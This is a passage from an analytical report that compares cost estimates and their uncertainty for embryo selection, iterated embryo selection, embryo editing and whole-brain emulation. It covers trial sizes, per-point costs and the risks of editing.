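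The biggest difference from emulation is that genetic enhancement doesn't require knowing how genes build a brain. An emulation's builders must decide whether to include dendrites, synaptic chemistry or gene expression, and that choice can change the computing cost a thousandfold. A selected embryo grows all of these by itself. A company selecting embryos needs only a correlation between genetic variants and test scores that holds up among siblings, and researchers can measure this in adults before anyone uses it to select an embryo.

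Researchers could also check the result directly with a trial that assigned couples at random to selection or to ordinary IVF. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

16 × (15 ÷ gain)²

children. This is 144 for a gain of 5 points and 576 for a gain of 2.5, both feasible numbers. The difficulty is the wait. Lin and Plomin found that their score predicted very little at ages 2 to 4 and predicted best at 25, so a trial that started now would give its clearest answer in the 2050s.

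Selection also produces its gains one child at a time, so a funder who stopped after 1,000 births would keep what had been gained so far. Stopping halfway through an emulation would leave the funder with a partial scan and some useful research, but no working mind.

### Lab-made eggs and iterated selection

The narrow range applies only to choosing among embryos that a couple can already produce. Larger gains would need technology that does not yet exist for human reproduction.

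Making eggs from ordinary cells would remove the limit on the number of embryos. City News Service reports that the start-up Conception is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, but the work is at an early stage. Even if it succeeds, the returns from testing more embryos diminish quickly. At Nucleus's price for a batch of 20, testing 1,000 embryos would cost about $450,000. With a score that explains 10% of the variance, this would add 5.7 points to the gain from testing ten embryos, and each extra point would cost roughly $77,000. Testing would probably become cheaper at that volume.

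Iterated embryo selection would use lab-made eggs and sperm to fit several generations of selection into the time before one birth:

1. Create embryos from several couples and select the highest-scoring embryo from each.
2. Grow stem cells from the selected embryos.
3. Turn those stem cells into eggs and sperm.
4. Combine them to make new embryos, and select again.
5. After several rounds, transfer one embryo to a womb.

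If each round selects the best of ten embryos and the effects keep adding up, a score that explains 10% of the variance gives 5.2 points per round, or about 52 points after ten rounds. The gain per round should shrink as the useful variants become universal among the embryos. Selection also favours variants whose effects researchers have overestimated by chance, so the true gain would be smaller than predicted.

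The larger doubt is whether genetic effects remain additive at such extremes. Lin and Plomin found that the relationship between score and ability was linear across their sample, which is good evidence for ordinary selection. But only 19 people in the study had scores more than three standard deviations above average, and their IQs in middle childhood averaged about 110. Each round of best-of-ten selection raises the score by 1.54 × √½, or about 1.1 population standard deviations. Three rounds would reach the edge of the tested range, and ten would reach nearly 11 standard deviations, higher than any human has ever scored.

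A rough calculation shows how far this widens the cost range. The inputs are guesses:

| | Low-cost case | High-cost case |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Births that share it | 1 million | 100 |
| Laboratory cost per birth | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Gain per child | 71 points (ten rounds, 19% of variance) | 11 points (three rounds, 5% of variance) |
| Cost per point | $700 | $9 million |

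The range is now 4.1 orders of magnitude, even though both cases assume that the technology works. Most of the increase comes from the research budget and the number of births it is spread across, which matter little for a test already on sale.

### Large-scale editing

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not be limited to variants the parents carry. However, it requires more knowledge than selection, because changing a variant that only marks the position of a causal one would have no effect. Such a marker is still useful for selection, since an embryo inherits whole stretches of chromosome and so tends to get the marker and the causal variant together.

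The individual effects are also tiny. According to Lin and Plomin, even the largest account for less than 0.05% of the variance in cognitive ability. For a variant carried on half of all chromosomes, the effect a of one copy, in standard deviations, follows from

variance explained = 2 × ½ × ½ × a²

If a variant explains 0.05% of the variance, a is about 0.032 standard deviations, or 0.47 IQ points, so a gain of 10 points would take at least 21 such edits. If the typical variant explained a tenth as much variance, it would take 67. If also only one edit in ten hit the variant that affects IQ, it would take about 670. Rarer variants can have larger effects, but these are harder to measure.

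Each edit adds some risk. If one edit in a thousand caused serious harm, an embryo with 67 edits would have a 6% chance of at least one such error, and an embryo with 670 would have a 49% chance. The cost of editing therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can identify the variants that matter, much as the cost of emulation depends on which biological details matter. Better mapping of those variants could cut the number of edits by a factor of ten, but nobody can reliably estimate what that mapping would cost.

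### Which comparison supports "tighter"

The claim that genetic estimates span a narrower range than emulation estimates can refer to the cost of one birth, of a whole programme or of each unit of added capability. The table gives each range in orders of magnitude. The first column covers couples who would not otherwise use IVF, at prices from $24,000 to $200,000. The emulation figures are repeated from earlier in the report and reflect only differences in the level of detail.

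| Measure | Embryo selection today | Iterated selection | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One birth, or one emulation's computer | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Whole programme | 0.9 | 2.0 for the research budget alone | 1.4 to 4.8 |
| One unit of added capability | 1.6 per IQ point | 4.1 per IQ point | No agreed unit |

Cost per birth clearly supports the claim for embryo selection as clinics now offer it. The price of embryo selection is known to within a factor of about eight, while the price of a computer to run an emulation is uncertain by a factor of thousands or more. For iterated selection, the cost is only slightly less uncertain than the computer's, and even that small difference depends on the guesses in the calculation above.

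Programme cost supports the claim less strongly. A programme of 100,000 selected births would cost $2.4 billion to $20 billion, and researchers have already built the scores it needs. That range is narrower than the one for emulation, but only slightly if synaptic chemistry turns out to need little computing power and automated proofreading works as reported. Programme cost does not support the claim for iterated selection and editing, because their research budgets are unknown.

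Cost per unit of added capability can't settle the comparison between genetic enhancement and emulation because they produce different things. The $273 billion emulation programme priced earlier would pay for 27 million embryo tests at $10,000 each. At 1.6 to 7.1 IQ points per test, these would add 44 million to 194 million points in total, spread across 27 million people who would take two decades to grow up. The same money spent on emulation would produce one mind, which at first would be no cleverer than the person scanned.

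But that mind could be copied without another scan. Each copy running in real time would need its own computer, which would cost $44 billion with 2026 hardware. If performance per dollar kept growing at 49% a year for the 20 years that the selected children took to reach adulthood, the price would fall to about $15 million. A project could then run thousands of copies of one skilled researcher for less than one computer would have cost in 2026.

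Comparing these outcomes requires deciding how many IQ points are worth as much as one copied mind. One funder might value an extra researcher as much as 1,000 points spread among strangers, and another as much as a million. This choice can change the comparison by a factor of 1,000, even before accounting for uncertainty about the cost of either technology.
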